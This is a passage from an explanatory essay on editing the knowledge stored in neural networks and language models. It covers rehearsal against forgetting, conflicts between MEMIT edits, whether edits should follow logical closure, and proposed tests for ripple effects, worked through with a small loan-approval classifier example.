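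Rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the training, can prevent this. Suppose the engineers start again from weights (2, 1, 1) and a threshold of 2.5 and take the step on both applicants at once, with refusal as the target for the first and approval for the second. The second target raises the weights on *a* and *b* by 0.19 each and lowers the threshold by the same amount. Combined with the changes from the first, this gives weights of about (1.88, 1.19, 0.69) and a threshold of 2.62. The homeowner now scores 2.57 and is refused, while the earner with a repaid loan scores 3.07 and is approved. The unit computes "*a* and *b*" on all eight combinations.

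Rehearsal requires suitable old examples, which are hard to choose for a language model that stores millions of facts. Rehearsal also preserves earlier corrections, as when Pahde and colleagues kept each old penalty in the loss while correcting the next fault. Yang and colleagues mention two other remedies, limiting how far the weights can move and training only a small set of them. But tight limits can keep a correction from reaching rephrased questions, as in the original ROME tests.

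### Writing in the consequences

Engineers could also edit the consequences directly. After changing the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, they could make further edits for its country, river and postal address. But MEMIT computes its key from the subject alone, so all these edits share one key but need different values, and the method can only find a compromise between those values.

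*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites MEMIT-Merge, which addresses these conflicts between edits about the same subject, and ChainEdit, which uses chains of logical rules to spread an edit to related facts. It also cites a 2026 paper by Baser, Yildiz and colleagues on predicting ripple effects from how entangled a model's representations are. Rules such as ChainEdit's restore some of the explicit knowledge that a network lacks, but someone has to supply or extract them.

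### Whether logical closure asks too much

One objection to the AGM standard is that no person meets it either. AGM agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, while people often overlook consequences and may hold contradictory beliefs for years. Hase and colleagues add that working out consequences takes effort. A sensible person thinks about a puzzling observation for a while and then stops, and a model that spent unlimited computation on consistency would have less left for its other tasks. Hase and colleagues also consider the view that a language model is more like a database than an agent, in which case its developers are responsible for keeping its contents consistent.

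This is a good argument against demanding every consequence, but the models in these experiments failed a much easier test. Someone who learned that the Space Needle was in Paris could easily name its country. Cohen and colleagues asked only about consequences within two steps, using facts the model already knew, and the same models did much better when the prompt contained the new fact. Human lapses also don't excuse damage to facts the edit should have left alone.

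If a language model is a database, its developers still need a way to keep it consistent. A reasonable standard would cover only consequences that matter for the model's use and that a competent person would draw when asked. The bank, for example, could require that repayment accounts follow loan decisions without requiring its network to derive every consequence of the lending policy.

### What to measure

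For a classifier with a few yes-or-no inputs, rectification gives the exact rule that the corrected classifier should match. Engineers can check the corrected loan unit against this rule on all eight input combinations. The single training step on the homeowner leaves one error, while the step with rehearsal leaves none. The same comparison works for networks built from rules if they have few enough inputs to check every combination or have been compiled into a circuit. If such networks matched the rectified rule and still matched it after more training on ordinary data, that would settle the question for them.

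Corrections made through further training, such as explanation penalties, mostly involve images. Nobody can list every possible image, so researchers would need separate test sets for the cases that should change, the decisions that depend on them, and the cases that should stay the same. Training a copy of the network for the same length of time without the correction would show how much of any forgetting was due to training alone.

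A decisive test of weight editing would combine the three kinds of experiment above. Researchers would correct a model's real mistakes, have it write its own answers, and ask about consequences and unrelated facts after one edit and again after 1,000. They would include AlphaEdit and give every method the same computation, as Hase and colleagues recommend. They would also compare each edited model with the unedited model given the correction in its prompt. If an edited model matched the prompted one on consequences without losing unrelated knowledge, that would show that editing can do what the logical standard reasonably requires.

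For corrections stored in a separate memory, the hardest questions are those that don't mention the corrected subject. A system that searches for corrections resembling the question may miss "the Space Needle is in Paris" when asked about the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the network would then answer from its old knowledge. Researchers should therefore measure how often the system finds a correction that is needed only as an intermediate step. They should also delete the correction afterwards and check that every answer returns to what it was.
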